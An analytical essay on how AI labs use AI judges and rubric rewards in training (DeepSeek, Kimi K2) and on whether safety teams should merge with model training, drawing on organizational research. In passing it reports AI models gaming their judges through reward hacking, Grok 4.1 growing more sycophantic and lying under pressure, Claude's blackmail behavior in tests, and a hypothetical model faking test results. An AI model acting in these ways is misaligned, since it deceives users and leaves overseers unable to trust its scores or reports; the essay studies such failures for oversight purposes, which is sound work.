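A program can check the answers to many math and coding problems, so RL on those problems doesn't need a judge. Most chatbot requests are open-ended and can't be checked this way. For these, DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 as its own judge, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model evaluated answers several times, and DeepSeek used the vote as feedback to train it. DeepSeek called this the Constitutional AI approach, which Anthropic had introduced two years earlier, and wrote that extra constitutional inputs could steer the model in a chosen direction.

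DeepSeek added an alignment method invented at a competitor to its training recipe, which is the fourth level of use. It credited the method with much better results in subjective evaluations, but didn't compare V3 with a version trained without it.

DeepSeek tested V3 as a judge on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better answer. V3 scored 87.0% with one judgment and 89.6% with six votes. The six-vote score was slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 88.7%. Voting helped most on reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%.

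If V3's mistakes were random, voting should have helped much more. If a judge had an 87% chance of being right on every question and its mistakes were independent, a majority of five votes would be right about 98% of the time. V3 was far less accurate than that with six votes, so it was mostly repeating the same mistakes. Voting can't remove mistakes that a judge makes consistently, and RL can teach a model to exploit them.

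### A judge that writes its own principles

In April 2025 DeepSeek published *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues), which describes a way to train a better model for judging answers. The model writes principles for judging a set of answers, critiques the answers, and scores each from 1 to 10. An ordinary reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. DeepSeek's model can write different principles each time, so a lab can get better scores by using more compute to run it repeatedly.

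The method, self-principled critique tuning, works as follows:

1. Researchers collect questions with several answers, where they already know which answer is best. A language model writes principles, critiques and scores for them. The researchers discard judgments that favor the wrong answer, along with questions that the model always judges correctly, and fine-tune the judge on the rest.
2. In RL, the judge writes new judgments. It earns +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score, and −1 otherwise.
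3. When the judge is in use, it scores the same answers up to 32 times, and the system adds up the scores.
4. Optionally, a second reward model estimates which judgments are sound, and the system counts only the better half.

For example, two essays might both get a 7 on the first reading. If the first essay then gets 8 and 7 on two more readings and the second gets 6 and 6, the totals are 22 and 19, which breaks the tie.

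The principles help only if they are good. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time with no principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. With principles that had already led to correct judgments, it was right 77.8% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge to write useful principles. Without this step, its average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 67.5%.

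The table compares several judges. All except GPT-4o are based on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model.

| Judge | Average accuracy on four benchmarks | Accuracy on answers with checkable correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Critique-trained judge, one judgment | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| Critique-trained judge, 32 votes | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Critique-trained judge, 32 votes with filter | 72.8% | 63.2% |
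| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 57.6% |

The new method scored better on average, and on RewardBench, 32 votes without a filter made the 27-billion-parameter judge about as accurate as a 671-billion-parameter one. But the last column is discouraging for oversight, because the ordinary reward model beat the critique-writing judge when answers were objectively right or wrong, even when the judge had 32 votes and a filter.

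Liu and colleagues tested the judge only on benchmarks and left its use in RL pipelines to future work. Six of the eight authors listed DeepSeek as an affiliation, including the lead author, who was an intern. The paper doesn't show whether any of them controlled the training recipe.

DeepSeek adopted a similar idea in its post-training recipe about a year later. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes post-training that no longer used conventional reward models, which output only a score. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek prepared rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and had the model in training judge answers against them. RL improved the model's answering and judging together. DeepSeek reported that this required only a small set of human annotations. The judging took place during the training of specialist models, which then taught the final one, so it affected the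 released model indirectly.

The description of V4 is too brief to establish that DeepSeek used the exact procedure from the 2025 paper. Still, judges trained with RL went fairly quickly from a research result to use in training a released model. This also saved DeepSeek a lot of human labeling, which would appeal to any post-training team.

### Kimi K2's critic

Moonshot gives a fuller account of how it uses such a judge in training. Its model Kimi K2 grades its own work on tasks that have no automatic check, and Kimi's announcement of the model gives writing a research report as an example. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes the "self-critique rubric reward":

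1. During SFT, Moonshot uses preference data to make K2 a competent judge.
2. In RL, K2 writes several answers to a prompt.
3. A K2 critic compares the answers in pairs using rubrics and ranks them. The ranking provides the training signal.
4. K2 also works on tasks with checkable answers, and Moonshot uses the results to keep updating the critic.

Suppose that, in the fourth step, K2 writes two sorting functions and only one passes the tests. Moonshot can then correct the critic if it rated the failing one higher. Moonshot hopes that a critic that gets better at judging code will also get better at judging essays. If it doesn't, K2 might learn to write essays that only its critic rates highly.

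Moonshot didn't report a separate test of this step. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to open-ended prompts, K2 had a win rate of 54.5% on hard prompts and 85.0% on creative writing. These good results are for the finished model, so they don't show how much the critic contributed.

The core rubrics cover clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone. Two further rules, meant to prevent reward hacking, forbid K2 from opening with a compliment to the user and from explaining why its own answer is good. Without the second rule, K2 could learn to raise its score by persuading the judge that its answers are good.

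Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may make K2 sound overconfident, because they penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward decisive answers. This is bad for oversight, because a supervisor who can't check an answer needs to know how confident the model really is.

Other parts of K2's training are closer to what oversight researchers want. When K2 has to follow complicated instructions, an extra check looks for answers that falsely claim to follow them. Another judge flags factual claims that the supplied text doesn't support. For safety training, one model keeps rewriting harmful requests as jailbreaks, K2 or a similar target answers them, and a judge decides whether each attack worked.

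By February 2026 Moonshot was using AI judges more widely. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), they scored chat as well as the work of coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished documents or other artifacts. Moonshot used several alternative rubrics so that the model couldn't score well by satisfying only one. The criteria included helpfulness, level of detail and visual appeal. Moonshot described a larger successor model that July in *Kimi K3* (2026).

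### Is this scalable oversight?

It is reasonable to call these methods scalable oversight because they extend a limited amount of human judgment to far more answers than people could grade. Liu and colleagues described their method as a way to scale human oversight, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes both their critique tuning and K2's rubrics. V4's design also has the advantage that the judge improves along with the model, so it shouldn't fall far behind.

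Supervising a model that has more knowledge than its judge is the harder problem. In these recipes the judge is usually the same model, or one about as capable. If a model hasn't learned that two drugs are dangerous together, it won't warn the user, and it won't mark the answer down for leaving out the warning. And if it has learned to mislead people, it might not penalize its own misleading answers.

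To test for this, a lab could plant hard-to-find errors and measure how many the judge catches, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. It would also need to train a stronger model against a weaker judge and check the result using information the judge never had. DeepSeek and Moonshot report general benchmark scores, which don't measure this.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a stronger judge reduces but doesn't eliminate a model's exploitation of judging errors. Better judging also can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. In the paper's experiments, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model to the original, while judges without it preferred the original. The gains were concentrated in criteria that reward including something, such as completeness.

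*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar problem in medical advice. After training, the model's answers covered more of the rubric, but they were less appropriate than the untrained model's answers when judged on physicians' criteria that training hadn't used. In one answer, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer can score well while omitting the most important advice. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call 911 and 1 point for each of six general tips. An answer with only the emergency advice gets 5, while one with only the six tips gets 6. The proposed fix is to award credit for a group of criteria only when the answer meets all of them. K2's critic ranks answers in pairs instead of adding up points, so it may avoid this flaw, but it could still favor answers that look complete.

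DeepSeek and Moonshot both adopted AI feedback, but this doesn't distinguish them much from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also trained released models on AI judgments. None of the post-training recipes described for V3, V4, K2 or K2.5 includes debate. Debate is older than Constitutional AI, so DeepSeek could have borrowed either. It chose Constitutional AI, which reduced labeling and improved ordinary answers. This supports cost and immediate usefulness as explanations for the choice more than it supports team boundaries.

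The ownership theory could still be right, though. If nobody at a lab works on debate, we shouldn't expect the lab to use debate in its models, even if its staff all work closely together.

### Meta's Responsible AI team

In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta was breaking up its separate Responsible AI team, moving most of the members to the group that built its generative AI products and the rest to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company. The team had worked on problems such as bias in Meta's AI systems, so it wasn't really an alignment research team, but the move brought people concerned with safety closer to Meta's product models.

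The reported move did not clearly change how Meta trained its models. Four months earlier, Meta had released Llama 2, which it trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The Llama 3 models of 2024 also received safety training, through supervised fine-tuning and preference data. In December 2023, only weeks after the move, Meta released Llama Guard, which classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Meta must have started that work before the move. Llama Guard is also separate from the main model, so it didn't need to be part of that model's training.

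Meta offers a better test of the ownership theory. In January 2024, researchers from Meta and New York University published *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, in which a version of Llama 2 graded its own answers and then trained on the results. Six months later, Meta's account of Llama 3 described a reward model trained on human comparisons, although earlier Llama models also graded some coding examples. DeepSeek added self-grading to V3 before the end of the year. Meta thus seems to have used self-grading less than DeepSeek, which had borrowed the idea from Anthropic, even though Meta's own researchers had developed a version of it. That fits the ownership theory, but six months is a short time to adopt a new reward, and Meta may have found that human comparisons worked better.

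Meta's later safety problems had less to do with how it organized training. Moving safety staff closer to training won't help much if the company gives them a bad rule to train on. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, and Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

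### xAI's small safety staff

xAI also uses AI judges. When it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, it said it had used reasoning models as reward models to improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment. But xAI's own tests found that Grok 4.1 was more sycophantic than Grok 4, with a rate of about 20% compared with 7%. It was also somewhat more likely to lie under pressure. xAI didn't establish whether the AI judges had caused this. OpenAI had run into a similar problem that April, when it trained GPT-4o partly on what users liked.

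xAI's published safety policy sets a lenient standard for honesty. Its August 2025 risk management framework aimed to keep the rate of dishonest answers on one benchmark below one in two. This is an evaluation target, the second level of use, and a model can meet it while lying in nearly half the cases.

xAI has fixed some of its worst failures outside training. In July 2025, after Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, xAI blamed instructions added to Grok's prompt and removed them. In January 2026, after Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including minors, X restricted image generation.

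That January, CNN reported that three members of xAI's already small safety staff had left, including the person who led safety work in post-training. They didn't give reasons publicly. The following month, former employees told The Verge that safety work at xAI had practically ceased to exist, and one said that Musk equated safety with censorship. They spoke anonymously after leaving the company, so their accounts may be one-sided. If they are accurate, xAI's safety staff worked close to the training recipe but lacked Musk's support, and moving them even closer would have made little difference.

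## Arguments for and against merging safety research with model training

xAI's safety staff worked close to the training recipe and OpenAI's Superalignment team worked far from it, but according to former employees, neither got the backing it needed. Neither arrangement has an obviously better record, and people inside and outside the labs still disagree about which to choose. Some of this disagreement comes from wanting different things from a safety team. If its job is to improve models, it should probably sit with the people who train them. If its job is to stop a bad release, that looks like a worse idea.

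### The case for merging

Mark Chen defended OpenAI's July 2026 merger by saying he wanted safety staff involved earlier. The Next Web interpreted this as giving them a say in model decisions from the start, rather than a final check before launch.

Problems get harder to fix as a release approaches. Suppose a coding environment accidentally rewards a model for faking test results. If a safety researcher notices the flaw while the team is still planning the RL run, the team can fix it in an afternoon. After the run, the lab has to retrain the model or patch it, which can take weeks. In the last few days before launch, it may only have time to add a filter.

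But involving safety staff early doesn't give them the authority to win an argument. The Substack newsletter aidatumpoint, in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, objects that OpenAI's safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, who reports to Chen, the head of research. A serious dispute therefore goes to someone who is also responsible for research progress. This worry is fair, but it applies to some extent at every lab, because a separate safety team only moves the conflict up to a chief executive who also wants both safety and a product.

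Merging should also give safety researchers better access to the training recipe. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude's blackmail problem to a gap in its safety data because they knew what the data contained. By contrast, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Obsolete called the company's safety procedures "very siloed".

A lab can give safety researchers access to post-training work without merging the teams, as Google DeepMind did when its interpretability researchers studied Gemini's post-training. But safety researchers who rely on the post-training team's cooperation can lose access when that team gets busy. A written right to see the training recipe would solve much of this problem with less disruption than a reorganization.

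The remaining argument for merging is that contact with real models keeps research focused on problems that exist. According to Dataconomy, Chen made a general version of this argument to the Financial Times, saying that combining research with deployment helps science by "speeding up feedback, learning cycles, and rigor". He was talking about all of OpenAI's research, but the point applies to safety. For example, an oversight researcher may study invented mistakes for two years and then find that real models make different ones.

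Chen made his remark in response to concerns about long-term research, at a time when OpenAI had wound down several projects outside language models and the teams behind its image and video generators had limited resources. This suggests that a company that keeps research close to its main product may give too little support to work that doesn't help that product, which could easily include research on debate.

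Being a separate team didn't protect Superalignment's resources either. Lawfare concluded from the team's dissolution that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. If that was the cause, neither a separate team nor one merged with model training would have kept its resources.

### The case for separation

Critics of the merger, whom The Next Web doesn't name, argue that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. For example, a researcher might find a worrying behavior two weeks before launch, when the manager who writes their performance review is responsible for launching on time. Even without an order to keep quiet, the researcher might not raise the problem, because doing so is unpleasant and the evidence is usually a bit ambiguous.

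A separate team avoids that pressure but may not have any power. OpenAI's leaders could reject the safeguards its advisory committee recommended, and Shah's team at Google DeepMind has no veto. Researchers who work on training may also make more convincing objections because they know the model better. A team gets leverage from a formal right to stop a launch, or at least to take an objection to someone who can. A lab can grant or withhold that right under either structure.

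Separation can also protect long-term work from deadlines. *OpenAI exodus*, a 2024 blog post about departures from OpenAI, described the company's safety work outside Superalignment as mostly RL from human feedback and other efforts with easy business cases. One would expect roughly this if product needs and release dates set the agenda.

Superalignment's early end shows how weak this protection can be. Deadlines also affect evaluators who never train models. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

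The best argument for separation may be that the people who train a model shouldn't also write the tests of its safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations, and a team trains it on the 500 scenarios in its own safety test. Misbehavior falls to 1% on the test but only to 18% elsewhere. The model is slightly safer, but the test now understates its misbehavior elsewhere by a factor of 18. Anthropic's training on scenarios like its blackmail test had a milder version of this effect.

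Keeping test data out of training helps, but it doesn't fully solve the problem if the same people work on both. Someone who knows what a hidden test measures can write training data for it without copying a question, perhaps without realizing it. Evaluators with a different boss are better protected, and outside evaluators better still. This is a good reason to separate final evaluation from training, but it has little bearing on whether to separate the people who invent oversight methods from training.

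### Robinson's missing backups

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helping write the Preparedness Framework and overseeing the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear, and that this is no longer good enough for such capable models.

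Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". The layers are meant to keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Robinson thought his former colleagues were smart and hardworking, so he wasn't proposing better hiring as the fix.

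Redundancy works only if the layers don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose three checks each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If they are independent, all three miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time. But suppose one launch in ten is so rushed that each check misses half the flaws. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.5³ ≈ 1.3%

which is about 13 times as high. Nearly all the remaining danger comes from the rushed launches.

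The strongest reason for applying Robinson's argument to team structure is that one bad decision can weaken training, safety research and final testing if the same executive sets the deadline for all three. But a separate safety team with the same launch date has much the same weakness. Robinson mainly blamed the culture, and a lab could add backups without moving anybody to a new team.

OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), it also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. Outside testers and monitors add layers of protection, so OpenAI's reply partly accepts the criticism.

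OpenAI had some recent evidence for its position. That same week, Constantin noted, it had shelved the launch of a version of Astra that failed the company's own safety tests. It did so less than three months after merging safety with research, so the merger evidently didn't make it impossible to stop a launch. It isn't clear who pressed for the decision, or whether OpenAI would have made the same one after a less embarrassing summer.

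### Does practical safety work speed up AI?

Another objection to merging, raised by some people in AI safety, is that research that solves today's alignment problems also makes today's models more useful, which brings in money and speeds up the arrival of dangerous models. A safety team that works next to the product team would presumably do more of this research.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI and helped invent RL from human feedback, answered the charge in January 2023 in a post called "Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research". He still thought his work on the method from 2017 to 2020 was justified. His argument had several parts:

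- Researchers need a working basic method before they can make progress on harder ones. Debate, for instance, also needs a way to train a model on an overseer's judgments.
- Human feedback wasn't very important commercially at the time. Training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies could fix many obvious faults with cruder tricks.
- As the method became more valuable, other people would have developed it anyway.
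- Holding it back could leave the world underestimating what AI could do, followed by a more sudden jump once someone made the models usable.

Christiano didn't defend every human feedback project. He thought alignment researchers should work on real alignment problems, and that improving the method didn't necessarily make progress on them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought human feedback had played a large part in the success of ChatGPT, which was then drawing enormous investment into AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. He thought it mattered more that anyone could now easily talk to the model.

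InstructGPT's popularity does not settle the dispute, because the model was trained with both imitation and human feedback, and Christiano's claim was about how much the feedback added. His argument that others would have invented the method anyway is plausible but hard to test. Even if he was right, introducing it a year earlier could have mattered.

This doesn't mean labs should keep the teams apart, because a company will probably adopt any safety idea that makes its models more useful, wherever its inventors work. OpenAI, for example, adopted RL from human feedback before it had a large post-training organization for safety researchers to merge with. Separation would mainly help by letting researchers choose problems with no commercial value.

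Christiano has since joined OpenAI's board. In an interview that Patel (2026) introduces in *Paul Christiano*, he said that better graders and fixes for reward hacking would help for the next few generations of models, but he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. On that view, a lab needs some people to improve current methods and others to work on what comes next, and it has to keep the first group's work from taking up everyone's time.

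### March's model of exploration and exploitation

Organizations had this problem long before AI labs existed. In "Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning" (1991), James March, an organizational theorist at Stanford, distinguished between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what an organization already knows. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, so organizations tend to shift toward it even when they need exploration to survive.

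March built a simple simulation. The world has 30 features, each either +1 or −1. Fifty people hold a belief about each one, which may be right, wrong or blank. The organization also has a shared set of beliefs, called the code, which starts out blank. In every round:

1. When a person's belief differs from the code's, the person adopts the code's belief with probability p₁.
2. The code learns from the people who currently know more than it does. Let k be the number of them who disagree with the code about a feature, minus the number who agree. If k is positive, the code changes with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ.

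For example, if seven better-informed people disagree with the code and four agree, k is 3. With p₂ = 0.5, the code changes with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%.

March found that an organization ended up knowing most when its people adopted the code slowly and the code learned from them quickly. People who conformed too fast gave up their unusual beliefs before the organization could find out which ones were right. Some turnover helped for the same reason, because newcomers knew different things, even though they knew less on average than the people they replaced.

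In March's model of organizational learning, p₁ is the rate at which members adopt the organization's shared beliefs, which he calls the code, and p₂ is the rate at which the code changes to reflect members' better ideas. If the code is a post-training team's shared view of how to train a model, merging safety research into the team probably raises both rates. The team hears more from safety researchers, but the researchers also start to think like the team. Isolating the researchers lowers both rates, so they keep their own ideas but nobody uses them. March's model works best when a group keeps its own views and the organization listens to it.

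March's simulation leaves out some of what makes safety difficult, though. Its code learns only from people who really do know more, while nobody can yet check which researchers are right about superhuman AI. The simulation also has no deadlines or conflicts of interest. It helps explain how a merged team could lose good ideas, but it can't determine who at a lab should be able to stop a release.

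### Separate teams under one senior leader

Charles O'Reilly and Michael Tushman studied a structure that comes close to March's best case. In "The Ambidextrous Organization" (Harvard Business Review, 2004), they looked at 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries. They call an organization ambidextrous if it gives a new project its own unit, with its own processes and culture, but connects that unit to the existing business through senior management.

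| Structure | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | about a quarter |
| Cross-functional team within the existing organization | 9 | none |
| Separate team without management support | 4 | none |
| Separate unit with shared senior leadership | 15 | over 90% |

Eight projects switched from one of the other structures to the ambidextrous one, and seven of them then did substantially better. Three switched away from the ambidextrous structure, and two of those then did substantially worse.

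One of the cases resembles Superalignment's history. In the 1990s, USA Today gave its website an independent team, but the team was too isolated to make much use of the newspaper's resources, and print managers had little reason to help a competitor. The newspaper later tied the website's leaders more closely to the rest of senior management while keeping the website separate, and results improved.

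The table is weak evidence despite the large differences it shows, because the sample is small and O'Reilly and Tushman didn't assign the structures at random. Even if unsupported teams succeeded 30% of the time, all four in a group of four would fail about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). Executives may also have given the best projects separate units and personal attention, so the quality of the projects would explain some of their success. And being "without management support" is close to a reason for failure in itself, so those teams' failure isn't surprising.

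The result is also hard to apply to safety because O'Reilly and Tushman counted a project as successful if it achieved its innovation goals, and the executive above it usually wanted the new product. A safety team may succeed by finding a reason not to launch a product. The executive responsible for both teams then has to accept a setback for one because the other did good work. The study therefore gives some support for using shared leadership to get new oversight methods into training, but almost none for using it to decide whether to release a model.

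"Google's Hybrid Approach to Research" (2012), by Google's research leaders Alfred Spector and Peter Norvig and their colleague Slav Petrov, argues for much closer integration of research and engineering. It describes small teams that did both, often writing code for real products from early in a project. This let researchers test ideas with real users on a huge scale, and they didn't have to hand a finished prototype to an engineering team that hadn't asked for it. Google tried to divide even long-term projects into steps that would be useful before the whole project was finished.

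This applies quite well to activation probes and cheap safety datasets, which a team can improve by watching what happens in production, but poorly to methods for supervising models that don't exist yet, since the intermediate steps may not help any current user. Spector and colleagues were also describing their own company, without a comparison group. Google was very successful in 2012, but it had many advantages besides how it organized research.

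### One method under three structures

Suppose a researcher invents a critic that reads every answer during RL and lowers the reward for claims the model can't support. Post-training costs $100 million per release, and the critic adds $10 million. Fewer false claims are worth $4 million to the current product. The researcher thinks gaining experience with the critic now will also prevent $15 million of harm from later models, whose claims people won't be able to check. These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the $15 million with much confidence.

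Someone also has to test the critic for side effects. A trial at a tenth of full scale requires an $11 million run with the critic and a $10 million comparison run without it, so the trial costs about twice as much as using the critic in one release.

If the researcher is on a separate team, they have to ask executives for $21 million to test something that customers may not notice. If the executives refuse, the researcher tries the critic on a small model and publishes the result. The head of post-training reads the paper and sees a $10 million cost, a $4 million benefit and no information about side effects on the real model, so it is sensible to decline to train with the critic. The team might still use it to check a sample of the finished model's answers, so the method could be used in evaluation without ever becoming part of training.

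In a merged team, the comparison run already exists for other experiments, so the trial now costs $11 million. The researcher finds that the critic makes answers too timid, and colleagues who know the recipe help fix this. But their manager is responsible only for the current release, so $10 million is still too much to pay for a $4 million benefit. The manager asks for a version that checks only claims about code, which costs $2 million and brings in $3 million. That version ships, so a safety method does reach the training recipe, but the part intended for future models is left out even though everyone behaved reasonably.

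Under the third structure, the researcher stays on a separate safety team, but its head and the head of post-training report to the same senior executive. The executive has the post-training team share its comparison run and approves the $11 million trial. If the executive multiplies the future benefit by a weight w, the full critic is worth adopting when

4 + 15w > 10

or when w is above 0.4. An executive who takes the later models seriously will adopt it. One who cares mostly about this year's launches might use a weight of 0.2, value the critic at $7 million and turn it down. The structure makes it possible for one person to count both benefits, but it can't make that person do so.

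Suppose the trial also shows that the model about to launch makes unsupported claims far more often than existing tests showed, and that fixing this would take six weeks. The separate team never got the money for the trial, so it doesn't know. The merged team finds out first, but the researcher has to report the problem to the manager whose launch would slip. With a shared executive, the head of safety can report it without going through post-training, but the delay affects that executive too. The head of safety would need the right to take the objection past that executive to the board or an outside evaluator, which none of the three structures provides by itself.
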